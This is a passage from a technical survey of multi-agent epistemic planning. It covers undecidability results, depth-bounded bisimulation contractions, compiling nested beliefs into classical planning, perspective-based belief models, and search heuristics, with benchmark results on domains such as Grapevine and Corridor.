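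In the two-agent version, each branch alternates between the agents' links. One agent considers it possible that the other considers it possible that the first considers something possible, and so on, for as long as the string requires. Nested beliefs act as unlimited memory. The alternation also makes the proof work under S5, so the result holds even if we assume perfect knowledge.

With a single agent, whether the problem is decidable depends on negative introspection, which means being aware of what one doesn't believe. If the agent has it, as in S5 and KD45, the problem stays decidable. Under KD45, believing that you believe something is equivalent to believing it, so nesting adds nothing. With one fact there are only six states, because the fact is true or false and the agent considers it true, considers it false or is unsure. Achilleos shows that without negative introspection, the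 problem is undecidable even with one agent.

### Merging worlds that make no difference

For any class of problem, a planner can keep its states small by merging duplicate worlds. Two worlds are *bisimilar* if they contain the same facts and, for every agent, each link from either world has a matching link from the other that leads to a bisimilar world. Merging all the bisimilar worlds in a state gives its *bisimulation contraction*, the state with the fewest worlds that preserves every belief at every depth. Applying the same action to two bisimilar states gives bisimilar states, so a planner can contract after each step without affecting later steps.

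One way to find the duplicates is to group the worlds by their facts, then keep splitting any group whose members' links lead to different groups until no group splits. After the robot's unnoticed look, three worlds matter: the actual one, $v$, and the two where nothing happened, $n_1$ (red) and $n_2$ (blue). Grouping by colour puts $v$ and $n_1$ together. But the robot considers only red possible in $v$ and both colours possible in $n_1$, so the group splits and all three worlds stay.

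Somebody then pulls off the cloth while both agents watch. The blue world disappears, leaving $v$ and $n_1$. In both, each agent considers only red possible, so this time the group doesn't split, and the two worlds merge into one. The human still hasn't noticed that the robot looked, but nothing in the model depends on that any more. If the model included a fact such as "the robot has looked", the worlds would stay separate, so extra bookkeeping facts can make the model larger.

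Contraction doesn't solve the problem of infinitely many states, because the strings in Achilleos's proof consist of worlds that differ from each other, and these strings can grow without end.

### Planning to a limited depth

A long string of that kind needs deep nesting. If a planner ignores all differences beyond some depth $b$, only finitely many states are left to tell apart. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, built an algorithm on this idea. It replaces each state with the smallest one that agrees with it on every formula of modal depth $b$ or less. For the state after the unnoticed look, this gives:

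| Bound $b$ | Worlds left | What the smaller state still records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The cube is red |
| 1 | 2 | Also that the robot knows the colour and the human doesn't |
| 2 | 3 | Also that the human wrongly believes the robot doesn't know |

Merging the worlds that agree to depth $b$ shrinks a state, but *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (2024) points out that the result isn't always minimal. In the cube example with $b=1$, this method would keep all three worlds, because the robot's beliefs at $v$ and $n_1$ differ. But evaluating a formula of depth 1 goes at most one link from the actual world, so only the facts at $n_1$ matter, and they are the same as in $v$. In general, a world $d$ links away from the actual one has to be accurate only to depth $b-d$, and a world nearer the actual one can replace it if the two agree to that depth. In the contracted state, the human's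 link to $n_1$ therefore leads to $v$ instead. This would give a wrong answer about what the human believes the robot believes, but that question has depth 2, and the algorithm doesn't evaluate formulas of that depth on a state with bound 1.

The result of these contractions could depend on the order in which the worlds were listed, so two equivalent states might look different, and a planner would have to do extra work to recognise a state it had already visited. Bolander and colleagues fix this by giving each world a *signature*, made up of its facts and, for each agent, the signatures, one level shallower, of the worlds that agent considers possible. They use signatures both to name the worlds and to choose between possible stand-ins. The resulting *canonical $b$-contractions* are identical whenever two states agree to depth $b$, so the planner can check for a repeat with a simple lookup.

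The search starts with $b$ equal to the modal depth of the goal and explores plans in order of length. If it finds no plan, it raises $b$ by one and tries again. It also records whether a contraction has lost any information. Until one does, the bound on a branch stays at $b$. After that, each action lowers the bound by the modal depth of its conditions, because evaluating a belief reduces the depth to which the state is still accurate. The algorithm skips an action whose conditions are too deep for the current bound, and abandons a branch once the bound would fall below the depth of the goal. For example, with a goal of depth 2 and $b=3$, a branch that has lost information can include one action with a precondition of depth 1, but not two.

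Two guarantees follow from this accounting. The algorithm is *sound* if $b$ is at least the depth of the goal, which means that any plan it returns also works in the full model with no limit on depth. It is *complete* for plans of at most $u$ actions if

$$b = c\cdot u + o,$$

where $c$ is the greatest modal depth in any action's preconditions and postconditions and $o$ is the depth of the goal. For a ten-step plan with preconditions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2, a bound of 12 is certain to be enough, though a much smaller one may do. If all the conditions are propositional, then $c=0$ and the depth of the goal suffices, which is why that row of the table is decidable.

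Raising $b$ without limit should therefore find a plan whenever one exists. If none exists, the search will run forever, as the undecidability results require. The guarantee needs the variant of the algorithm that remembers visited states. The simpler tree search in the 2024 preprint doesn't remember them, so if some propositional action is always available and there is no plan at the current bound, it can repeat that action forever and never reach the next bound.

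### How much it saves

For a fixed bound $b$, the variant that remembers visited states runs in $(b+1)$-EXPTIME. The tower of exponentials comes from counting signatures. With $p$ facts and $a$ agents, the number of different signatures is

$$N_0 = 2^p, \qquad N_h = 2^{\,p + a N_{h-1}}.$$

One fact and two agents give 2 signatures at depth 0, 32 at depth 1 and $2^{65}$, or about 37 billion billion, at depth 2. This growth is why each extra level takes so much more computation than the last, although a real planner faces fewer states because the count includes some whose links break the rules for knowledge and belief. Bolander and colleagues also prove that planning is tractable, in a technical sense, if the number of agents, the number of facts, the depth of the goal, the depth of the actions and the length of the plan all have fixed limits. Dropping any one of these limits makes it intractable.

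Actual running times are more encouraging than these upper bounds. In the preprint, the depth-bounded tree search was consistently faster than an ordinary breadth-first search that used full bisimulation contractions, on benchmarks such as the coin in the locked box. Both searches usually explored about the same number of states, so the speedup came mostly from the depth-bounded search's smaller states.

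The largest reported difference is on Switches, a problem the researchers designed to favour their method. One agent has to turn on a row of switches, each watched by a different supervisor, while everyone else believes that nothing has happened. The goal has depth 0, so the new algorithm needs only one world per state, whereas the ordinary search keeps track of what every supervisor has missed. With eight switches, the new algorithm took 16 seconds and the ordinary search took 5 minutes. With nine, the new algorithm took 3 minutes, and the ordinary search had not finished after 30 minutes. Part of the gap is probably because the new algorithm, at bound 0, also skips all the actions in which agents tell each other about the switches, while the ordinary search does not. The new algorithm could still be improved, because a tree search separately explores the 40,320 orders in which eight switches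 can be turned on, although at bound 0 they pass through only 256 different states.

The version that Bolander, Burigana and Montali published in 2025 includes a new planner, DAEDALUS. They compared it with EFP 2.0 on several established benchmarks and report "effective performance improvements". Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues built EFP 2.0 (*EFP 2.0*, 2020) to try out other ways of representing epistemic states. It is an independent system with its own optimisations, so this test is more demanding than the one in the preprint. The times for Switches come from the preprint's comparison and don't show how much DAEDALUS improves on EFP 2.0.

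*Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Feng and Lakemeyer, 2026) builds the limit into the problem. Each agent has a theory of how actions work, which includes the other agents' theories down to a fixed depth. The method turns a question about a future state into one about the initial state without exceeding that depth, which makes planning decidable. The algorithm finds the shortest plan, but the modeller must choose the depth in advance, whereas Bolander and colleagues' algorithm can raise it as needed.

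### Choosing the bound

The depth of the goal is the lowest bound worth trying, and if all the actions have propositional conditions, it is also the highest. Otherwise the modeller can sketch a likely plan and add up the depths of its conditions. Suppose the robot has to tell the human that cube 4 is behind the tower, so that the human can fetch it. The robot must believe this to tell the human, and the human must believe it to fetch the cube, so each action has a precondition of depth 1. The goal, a finished tower, has depth 0, so a bound of 2 is sure to be enough, however many purely physical steps the plan also contains. This is usually much smaller than $c\cdot u+o$, which counts every step as if it were as deep as the deepest one.

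If the bound is too low, the planner leaves out some actions, but its plans are still valid as long as the bound is at least the depth of the goal. At bound 0 the planner considers neither telling nor fetching. If the robot can reach cube 4, the planner returns a plan in which the robot places the cube itself, and then stops, because the algorithm looks for the lowest depth that works, not the best plan. A plan with strange detours, or one in which the robot never asks for or offers information, is a reason to rerun the search with $b$ one or two higher and compare the results.

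If only the human can reach the cube, the search at bound 0 fails. This failure proves that no plan exists if all the conditions are propositional, or if the search examined every state it could reach, skipped no actions and lost no information in a contraction. Otherwise, a search with a higher depth bound might succeed, so a planner should report what it skipped along with the failure to help the modeller tell these cases apart.

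If the modeller leaves a belief out of a precondition, no value of $b$ makes up for it. For example, if "the human takes cube 4 from behind the tower" requires only that the cube be there, then at bound 0 the planner will return the plan that failed in the opening example, and it would accept that plan at every higher bound too.

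## Rewriting nested beliefs for a standard planner

If the depth of nesting is limited, a planner can work without possible worlds. There are then only finitely many beliefs of a simple enough form, and a program can turn each one into an ordinary fact. "Cara believes that the secret is true" becomes a true-or-false variable, like "cube 1 is on the table", and an existing planner can search for a plan without treating beliefs differently from other facts. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) describes such a translation, or *compilation*, in detail.

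A standard planner has no information about what the labels mean, so it would accept a state in which Cara believes both that the secret is true and that it is false. The compilation therefore has to encode the logic of belief as extra effects of the actions.

### Beliefs that fit into one fact

The translation covers only beliefs that a single chain of operators can express. Muise and colleagues call these *restricted modal literals*. The rule for building them is

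$$\varphi ::= q \mid \neg q \mid B_i\varphi \mid \Diamond_i\varphi,$$

where $q$ is a fact and $\Diamond_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ considers $\varphi$ possible. If $s$ is Anna's secret, "Ben believes that Cara considers the secret possible" is the literal $B_b\Diamond_c s$. Not believing something is equivalent to considering its opposite possible, so $\neg B_i\varphi$ is the same as $\Diamond_i\neg\varphi$, and the negation of any restricted modal literal is another one. The rule has no "or".

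A *proper epistemic knowledge base* is a set of these literals, all of which hold together. Muise and colleagues took the idea from Lakemeyer and Lespérance. Conveniently, if the set is consistent, no two literals combine to imply a third that neither implies alone. Beliefs in general can combine this way. If Ben believes that the cube is red and that red cubes are large, he should also believe that this cube is large, which doesn't follow from either belief by itself. The set can't contain "red cubes are large", because that means "a cube is not red, or it is large", and an "or" isn't allowed.

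A program can therefore work out what a knowledge base implies by taking the literals one at a time. It only has to apply principle D, by which an agent who believes something also considers it possible. For example, $B_bB_cs$ implies $\Diamond_bB_cs$, $B_b\Diamond_cs$ and $\Diamond_b\Diamond_cs$, and no other new literals.

The number of literals is easy to count. Each of $p$ facts gives two literals with no operators, the fact and its negation. Every operator placed in front can be a belief or a possibility for any of $n$ agents, which gives $2n$ choices. Up to depth $d$ there are

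$$2p\sum_{k=0}^{d}(2n)^k$$

literals. The total is smaller if the program merges neighbouring operators of the same agent, as the KD45 principles allow. For 3 agents and 5 facts:

| Depth | All literals | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 430 | 310 |
| 3 | 2,590 | 1,270 |

Muise and colleagues describe the merging, but the fact counts they report match the formula without it.

A finite number of facts means a finite number of states, which avoids the undecidability of the unrestricted problem. The number of facts still grows exponentially with depth, so it helps to keep $p$ small. Muise and colleagues therefore let the modeller mark some facts, typically things like a map of the building, as *always known*. Everybody knows the value of such a fact at all times, and this is common knowledge, so the compiler creates no nested beliefs about it. An always-known fact may change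 during the plan, as long as the change depends only on other always-known facts.

### One action, step by step

Grapevine is a benchmark about gossip, designed by Muise and colleagues. Each agent starts with a secret. Agents can walk between connected rooms, and they can tell everyone in the room a secret they believe, or lie and state its opposite. Everyone always knows who is in which room, but only the agents in a room hear what is said there. A listener who already has an opinion about the secret keeps that opinion.

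Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara are in room 1 and Anna shares her secret. The modeller has to write very little:

- *Precondition:* Anna is in room 1 and believes $s$.
- *Effect:* anyone in room 1 who considers $s$ possible comes to believe $s$.
- *Awareness:* an agent notices the action if that agent is in room 1.

The compiler replaces "anyone" with each agent in turn. For Cara, this gives a *conditional effect*, which adds $B_cs$ only if she is in room 1 and $\Diamond_cs$ is in the state. Cara had no opinion before, so the state also contains $\Diamond_c\neg s$, and adding $B_cs$ alone would make it describe her as both certain that the secret is true and open to its being false. Muise and colleagues repair this with *ancillary* effects, which the compiler generates from the existing effects. The table shows these effects for Cara as the listener and Ben as a witness.

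| Rule | Condition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect as written | Cara is in room 1; $\Diamond_cs$ | $B_cs$ | |
| Delete the opposite of anything added | Same | | $\Diamond_c\neg s$ |
| Add whatever follows, and delete its opposite | Same | $\Diamond_cs$ | $B_c\neg s$ |
| Allow for uncertainty | Cara is in room 1; the state does not contain $B_c\neg s$ | | $\Diamond_c\neg s$, $B_c\neg s$ |
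| Update the witness | Cara and Ben are in room 1; $B_b\Diamond_cs$ | $B_bB_cs$ | |
| Apply the earlier rules to the witness | Same | $\Diamond_bB_cs$, $B_b\Diamond_cs$, $\Diamond_b\Diamond_cs$ | $\Diamond_b\Diamond_c\neg s$, $B_b\Diamond_c\neg s$, $\Diamond_bB_c\neg s$, $B_bB_c\neg s$ |

Conversely, whenever an effect deletes a literal, another rule also deletes anything that would imply that literal. In this example, the rule produces nothing new because the only candidate, $B_c\neg s$, is already on the list.

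The uncertainty rule applies when the state leaves open whether Cara would accept the secret. The planner then deletes $\Diamond_c\neg s$ without adding $B_cs$, which leaves open whether she now believes it. The published version of this rule seems to contain a mistake. It checks whether the negation of "Cara is in room 1" is in the state, but the state never contains negations of always-known facts. Taken literally, the rule would therefore make Cara's belief uncertain even when she is known to be in another room. The program probably avoids this, since its reported fact counts are consistent with storing those negations.

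The compiler repeats the witness rules for every pair of agents and stops at the depth the modeller chose. At depth 3, it would also generate Dan's beliefs about what Ben believes about Cara. The finished action is long but ordinary, with preconditions and conditional effects that mention only labels. Each state contains everything that follows from it, so checking a nested belief takes a single lookup.

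One of the paper's sample problems shows why the witness rules matter. Cara has to end up believing Anna's secret while Ben believes that Cara believes the opposite, which takes four actions. Ben walks to the next room, Anna shares the secret, Ben comes back, and Anna then says in front of both of them that it is false. Cara already believes the secret and keeps that belief. But Ben missed the first conversation, so the state still contains the literal that he believes Cara is open to either answer, and the witness rule adds that he believes she has accepted the lie. The planner's solution also has four actions, plus one step that sets up the initial beliefs.

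Muise and colleagues prove that if the modeller's description is consistent, the translated problem has a plan exactly when the original, depth-limited problem does. The translation also works for policies. Asking Ben a yes/no question becomes an action with two possible outcomes, one for each answer, which a FOND planner can handle.

### What the compilation costs in practice

Muise and colleagues call both the restricted planning problem and their system RP-MEP, for "restricted perspectival multi-agent epistemic planning". They tested the system on several domains, including Corridor, which comes from earlier work. In Corridor, people in neighbouring rooms can also overhear an announcement. The table gives selected results for Corridor and Grapevine.

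| Domain | Agents | Depth | Facts | Compiling (s) | Planning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Corridor | 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.65 | 0.68 |
| Corridor | 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.69 | 3.33 |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776.10 | Out of memory |
| Grapevine, 8 goals | 4 | 1 | 116 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Grapevine, 8 goals | 4 | 2 | 628 | 13.02 | 2.35 |
| Grapevine, 8 goals | 8 | 2 | 4,436 | 254.20 | 337.48 |

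The formula accounts for these numbers. Corridor has one secret, which produces 222,222 literals with 5 agents and depth 5; the other 40 facts are always known. Grapevine with 4 agents has 4 secrets, which produce 584 literals at depth 2, and the always-known facts add another 44, for a total of 628. Without the always-known category, positions and doors would need nested beliefs too, and the total would be 3,796.

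Muise and colleagues conclude that compiling is the bottleneck and that planning is typically fast. This is true of most of their problems, but planning took longer than compiling in the largest Grapevine problems. They also say that most of the useful applications they have found need only depth 1 or 2, which the method handles well.

The longest plans came from a set of 20 search-and-rescue problems, in which agents look for survivors in a building and decide what to tell each other. These problems needed 594 to 1,728 facts, and the whole process took from under 1 second to 26 seconds. One plan had 73 steps, and the planner found it in 0.59 seconds once the compiler had finished. An older version of the same planner had timed out on that problem. On another rescue problem, planning time fell from 1,608 seconds to 18. Muise and colleagues got this speedup just by replacing the planner, which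 is probably the best practical argument for compiling.

Comparisons with other epistemic planners were harder to arrange. EFP 2.0, which works with possible worlds, could represent Grapevine but not the false beliefs in Corridor. On the 4-agent Grapevine problems with 2 or 4 goals, the compilation took 0.5 to 9.3 seconds, while EFP 2.0 took 39 seconds to 57 minutes. With 8 goals, EFP 2.0 reached the one-hour limit, and with 8 agents it ran out of memory.

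Much of this gap came from facts irrelevant to the goal. When the researchers removed them by hand, EFP 2.0 solved one of the depth-2 problems in 0.91 seconds, compared with 9.28 for the compilation, but EFP 2.0 was still slower on the other three with reported times. EFP 2.0 also hardly slows down as the nesting gets deeper. The result therefore supports compilation for shallow beliefs and many goals, but it comes from a single domain.

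The other planner in the comparison was MEPK, from *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change*. It ran out of memory within seconds on the smallest Grapevine problem. But MEPK doesn't generate the uncertainty and witness effects itself, so the researchers had to write them all out, and a description of fewer than 100 lines grew to over 12,000. They acknowledge that the comparison was not fair.

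### What a list of literals cannot hold

The most serious restriction is that restricted modal literals cannot contain "or". No set of them can express what the human learned by watching the robot look under the cloth, $B_h(B_r\,red \lor B_r\,\neg red)$. Including either $B_hB_r\,red$ or $B_hB_r\,\neg red$ would overstate what the human learned, and leaving out both would lose the fact that the robot has looked.

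The loss also affects later beliefs. Muise and colleagues give an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, each open an envelope and read the letter inside while the other watches. If Bob reads it first, he already knows the content when he sees Alice read it, so the model correctly has him conclude that she believes it too. If Alice reads it first, Bob should reach the same conclusion once he has read it himself. The compiled model misses this because, when Alice read the letter, Bob could only have thought "she now believes it is true or believes it is false", and the state could not store that belief. In the cube example, a robot planning with this model might tell the human something the human has already worked out.

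Muise and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. First, standard planners usually don't accept "or" even between plain facts, so adding restricted modal literals doesn't reduce what they can express and makes some problems easier to model. Second, fully supporting disjunctive beliefs would require a translation step that takes doubly exponential time on the formulas alone. A modeller who needs a particular disjunction can encode it by hand, but must then make sure every action handles it correctly.

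This is a reasonable defence for someone who would otherwise use a classical planner. It is weaker for human-robot work, where agents routinely see that somebody has looked at something. The researchers more or less concede this when they report that "knowing whether" is by far the most common kind of disjunctive knowledge in their applications and name it as the next thing to add.

The depth limit is a smaller problem. As in Feng and Lakemeyer's method, the modeller fixes it in advance. If a plan needs one more level, the compiled problem has no solution, and the modeller must compile again with many more facts.

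A state in this model also lists only what one agent, the *root*, believes, including its beliefs about everyone else. This suits a robot that may be wrong about the table. Favier and colleagues and Shekhar and colleagues both assumed that the robot was never wrong about it. But the plan still prescribes every agent's actions, so this planner does not account for what partners might choose to do on their own.

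### Compiling possible worlds instead

Kominis and Geffner (2015) made nearly the opposite choice in *Beliefs In Multiagent Planning*. They kept the possible worlds and encoded them in the language of a classical planner, using techniques developed for a single agent who can't see everything. Agents can therefore have disjunctive knowledge. The test problems included the muddy children puzzle, which depends entirely on such knowledge. In the puzzle, children work out whether their own foreheads are dirty from what they see and from the others' silence.

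In exchange, all the agents must start with the same set of possible worlds, every action must be public, and physical actions must be deterministic. The human can watch the robot look under the cloth and learn that the robot knows the colour, but the robot can't look unnoticed, and nobody can hold a false belief. Muise and colleagues' method can handle the unnoticed look and the false belief, but not the human's "it knows one or the other". Any progress in classical planning carries over to both methods.

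Compilation is still used in *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated homes, which translates goals about nested knowledge into classical planning with special "inform" actions. In its worked example, one agent puts a bowl on a table, and another must know that the first knows where it is. The plan includes one message giving the bowl's location and a second saying "I know this". A person who heard the first message would assume the second. When each belief is a separate fact, a planner can make such inferences only if someone has written a rule for them.

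### Computing beliefs from what agents have seen

The alternative is to store no beliefs. The planner in *What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019) tracks only the physical state and computes what an agent knows when a precondition or goal depends on that knowledge. This method is now called *planning with perspectives*.

The modeller writes a *perspective function* $f_i$ for each agent, which takes a state and returns the part of it that agent $i$ can see. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true and the agent sees every variable in it. For nested knowledge, the program applies one function to the result of another. For example, $f_c(f_b(S))$ is the part of the state $S$ that Ben can see Cara seeing. To find what Ben and Cara commonly know, the program keeps only what both can see, applies both functions to that, and repeats until a round removes no more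 variables. Every earlier round removes at least one variable, so the process always ends.

Only the rules about who sees what change from one domain to another. In Corridor, an agent perceives what happens in its own room or the next one, but in Grapevine it perceives only what happens in its own room. Hu and colleagues also modelled cameras that see whatever lies within a certain angle. This rule takes a few lines of geometry in a programming language but would be tedious to write as a list of facts.

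With the new method, deeper nesting adds a few function calls but no new facts. In Corridor with three agents, the planner had 13 facts at every depth, while the compilation needed 18,702 at depth 5. In Grapevine with 8 agents, 8 goals and depth 2, the new method took about 0.3 seconds and the compilation took 228 seconds. At depth 3, the new method took 0.4 seconds and the compilation ran out of memory. Part of the difference at depth 2 may come from the search, because the systems used different search algorithms. Hu and colleagues' algorithm was too slow on the compiled problems. In the smaller problems, however, the compiler alone took far longer than the entire new method.

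This first version covers only knowledge. Agents know what they currently see and have no memory, so they can't hold false beliefs. The version also can't represent disjunctions, because a perspective is a single partial state rather than a set of alternatives. It therefore can't handle the muddy children puzzle unless the modeller adds possible worlds back into the state by hand, as Kominis and Geffner did.

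### Remembering what was there

In 2023 Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, in *Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*, added belief by having agents believe what they last saw until they see otherwise. The human who saw cube 4 at the left edge and then looked away still believes it is there. When the human sees it behind the tower, they update their belief to match. Some possible-worlds models fail here because the new observation leaves the human with no possible world. A perspective avoids this problem because it has only one value for each variable, and the new observation replaces that value.

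To apply the rule, the program needs the whole history of the plan, not just its latest state. For each variable, it finds the last time the agent saw it and looks up the value at that time. This is easy when the history is complete, but a nested belief starts from another agent's incomplete memory. Suppose a coin lies heads up in a box. Anna looks into the box and steps back. Then Ben, who saw her look, looks in and sees heads. The program has to work out what Ben believes Anna believes from his memory, which doesn't include the coin's value when she looked.

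Ben did not see the coin when Anna did. In such cases the program uses the last value he saw before that moment or, if there is none, the first value he saw afterwards. Here that value is heads. If the coin then flips while Ben is still looking, he believes that it shows tails and that Anna believes it shows heads, which is right.

The case of Alice and the envelope has the same structure, so this method derives the conclusion that the compilation missed, but only after Bob has read the letter. Until then, the letter's content is missing from his perspective, and the statement that he believes Alice can see that content evaluates to "unknown" under the 2023 definitions.

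The rule can also give wrong answers. If the coin had flipped between the two looks, Anna would have seen heads and Ben tails, and Ben would have wrongly concluded that she had seen tails. Hu and colleagues accept this and mention other possible rules, such as taking the nearest observation or forgetting old ones, but say that no rule would be right in every case. Their position seems fair, since people make the same mistake, but a robot that relies on such a rule should treat its conclusions as guesses.

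The time to evaluate a belief grows only in proportion to its depth, and the beliefs satisfy the KD45 principles. In exchange for this speed, the program sometimes returns "unknown" where slower reasoning would settle the question. A later paper, *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), extends the method to groups and common belief.

The experiments were mixed. In Corridor, every problem took less than a second. The compilation needed up to 1,349 seconds and had no result for the largest. In Grapevine the order was reversed:

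| Agents | Depth | Goals | Justified perspectives (s) | Compilation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2,053.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 5,707.9 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Over 6,000 | 329.2 |

Hu and colleagues say in their abstract that their planner solves benchmarks more efficiently than the best existing one. These figures support that claim for Corridor but mostly not for Grapevine. The main reason is that they used a plain breadth-first search, which tries all short plans before any longer one. On the 4-agent problem with 4 goals and depth 2, it expanded 31,709 states, while the compilation's planner expanded 17. Sharing a secret has a belief as its precondition, so the program also had to evaluate beliefs over a million times, at about 5 milliseconds each. To avoid so many evaluations, the planner needs better guidance about where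 to search.

### Values that change while nobody looks

Assuming that what an agent last saw is still true works for cubes and coins, but not for a ball in flight or a person walking behind a wall. In *Beyond Static Assumptions*, Hu, Li and Xu (2026) have agents predict unseen values instead. In their Predictive Justified Perspective model, each variable has a type, such as "static" or "changes at a constant rate", and each type has a function that estimates unseen values from seen ones. For static variables, the function returns the last value seen, as before.

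A prediction function must agree with everything the agent observed, and it must still predict the same values when its own predictions are added to the observations. These two conditions ensure that an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs are correct, and Hu and colleagues prove that the KD45 principles then hold.

In their version of Grapevine, secrets are numbers that change with time. In one example, Anna's number is $t+3$ at time $t$, and when she lies she says $t+1$. She tells Ben and Cara the true value at time 1, when it is 4, and at time 3, when it is 6. Cara then leaves the room, and at time 6 Anna lies to Ben and says 7. Everybody knows that the number changes at a constant rate, and estimates it by drawing a straight line through the two nearest observations. At time 7, Cara's line through 4 and 6 gives 10, which is correct, while Ben's line through 6 and 7 gives 7.33. Ben correctly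 believes that Cara's estimate is 10, but Cara wrongly believes that he agrees with her.

The researchers then had a planner find such situations itself, again with breadth-first search and with three agents. Three of the problems differed only in the depth of the belief in the goal. The search generated 1,211 states for each, and the total time rose from 0.53 seconds at depth 1 to 0.93 at depth 3 and 1.33 at depth 5. Under the compilation's formula, going from depth 1 to depth 5 with three agents multiplies the number of literals by more than 1,300.

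Goals that involved a misunderstanding were much harder. In one, Cara had to believe the correct value while Anna was wrong about what Cara believed. Finding the 7-step plan took 73 seconds because the search generated about 64,000 states. Planning with secrets that followed a parabola or a sine wave took 10 to 11 seconds, because agents need at least three observations to predict them and the plans are longer. Fitting the line by regression instead of through two points raised the total time from 0.53 to 0.60 seconds, so prediction adds little time.

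No other epistemic planner handles changing values, so there was nothing to compare these times with. The agents also have an easier task than a real observer would, because the modeller tells them what kind of change to expect and they only have to estimate the numbers. The prediction function is defined for each variable, not for each agent, so all agents extrapolate in the same way. Ben and Cara can disagree because they have heard different things, but the model cannot represent a person who watches the same ball as the robot and expects it to land somewhere else.

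## Guiding the search and comparing epistemic planners

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky's planner was slow on Grapevine mainly because its breadth-first search *expanded* so many states, generating every state that could be reached from each one by a single action. A search can avoid much of this work by using a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to choose which states to expand first. Standard planners have had good heuristics for decades. Planners that work with possible worlds need different heuristics, and those developed so far work well in some domains and badly in others.

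### Why the classical estimates break down

A classical planner often gets its estimate by solving an easier problem, in which actions add facts but never delete any. The formula $S' = (S \setminus D) \cup A$ then becomes $S' = S \cup A$. The planner can arrange the facts in layers to form a *planning graph*. Layer 0 holds the facts that are true now, and each further layer adds the effects of every action whose preconditions are in the layer before. If cube 1 is on the table, "the robot holds cube 1" appears in layer 1 and "cube 1 is the base of the tower" in layer 2, so the base is about two steps away. The graph soon stops growing because the number of facts is finite.

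This simplification has no obvious counterpart for possible worlds. An agent comes to believe something when it stops considering the alternatives possible. When the robot looks under the cloth, it learns the colour because its link to the blue world disappears. In a relaxed problem that never deleted links, no agent could learn anything. The planner could accumulate beliefs instead, but there are infinitely many, so the layers might never stop growing.

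Comparing a state with the goal is also harder. A classical planner can at least count the goal facts that are still missing, but infinitely many epistemic states satisfy a goal like "the human believes that the robot knows the colour". In the appendix to *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani give this as a reason for not representing the goal as a Kripke model, since any model they picked would favour states that happened to resemble it.

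Compiling beliefs into facts avoids both problems, because an action can add or delete a compiled belief like any other fact. This is a large part of why compilation is fast.

### Planning graphs for beliefs

Le, Fabiano and colleagues (2018) built two planners that accept common knowledge and beliefs nested to any depth. EFP uses breadth-first search. PG-EFP uses a heuristic based on an *epistemic planning graph*, which Fabiano (2018), in a master's thesis on the same planners, proposes as the counterpart of the classical planning graph. H-EFP, which Fabiano and colleagues published in 2024, extends this work. It has four ways of scoring a state and can run them side by side:

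- **SUB** counts how many parts of the goal the state already satisfies.
- **C_PG** gives each belief formula a score based on its distance from the layer of the graph where the goal holds, then adds up the scores for the state.
- **L_PG** builds a new graph from each state and counts its layers. Fewer is better.
- **S_PG** repeats C_PG's calculation for every state the search reaches.

SUB is simple, but its score doesn't improve when a step only prepares for later ones. In the earlier gossip problem, the goal was for Cara to believe Anna's secret and for Ben to believe that Cara believed the opposite. The plan starts with Ben leaving the room, which satisfies neither part of the goal, so SUB rates the new state no better than the old one. The planning-graph scores are meant to improve after such steps, but L_PG and S_PG have to build a graph for every state.

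Fang and Lin's *Heuristic Strategies for Accelerating Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* proposes two strategies for improving the search in a different planner, MEPK, which applies belief change to formulas.

### Learning the distance from solved problems

Briglia and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the distance to the goal, and built it into *deep*, their new implementation of EFP. They used a graph neural network because an epistemic state is already a graph, with worlds as nodes and links as edges, each labelled with an agent. The network keeps a list of numbers for every node and updates it in rounds:

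$$m_w = \sum_{u} \psi(x_w, x_u, a_{uw}), \qquad x_w^{\text{new}} = \phi(x_w, m_w).$$

Here $x_w$ is the current list for world $w$, and $m_w$ is the sum of the contributions from every world $u$ with a link to $w$. The term $a_{uw}$ encodes the agent on that link. Training adjusts the small networks $\psi$ and $\phi$. After two rounds, the program averages the lists over all nodes, and a final network turns the average into a distance. Information travels only two links in two rounds, while a belief of depth 3 depends on a chain of three, so the network can probably register deeper nesting only indirectly.

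Each world first has to become a number. Its facts alone aren't enough, because after the robot's unnoticed look, the actual world and one where nobody looked contain the same facts. Briglia and colleagues tried three encodings:

- *Order of appearance* numbers the worlds as the planner meets them. It is cheap, but the same world may get a different number in another run.
- *Hashing* computes a number from the facts and a counter that separates worlds with identical facts. The number is the same in every run, but changing a single fact can produce a completely unrelated one.
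- A *bitmask* uses one bit for each fact, plus some for the counter. Similar worlds get similar codes, but the network needs more training data.

Hashing and the bitmask each solved 75 of 79 problems, and order of appearance solved 74. On the problems all three solved, hashing expanded the fewest states, typically 45, compared with 55 and 87 for the other two. The researchers chose hashing, which also required fewer resources to train than the bitmask.

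The network also needs the goal as input, or it would learn distances that apply to only one goal. The program therefore breaks the goal formula into a tree of belief operators, connectives and facts, and attaches the tree to the state's graph. The tree and the graph use the same identifiers for agents.

To produce training examples, deep explores a problem depth-first down to a fixed limit. Whenever it finds a goal state, it works backwards and labels each state on the path with its distance to the nearest goal. One run can yield tens of thousands of examples. With 10 actions and a depth of 25, there could be $10^{25}$ states, too many to explore, so the program skips branches at random. A label can be too high if the nearest goal was in a skipped branch. The researchers also discard states from which the search found no goal, so the network gets no examples of dead ends.

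During planning, the search always expands the state with the lowest

$$f(s) = h(s) + d(s),$$

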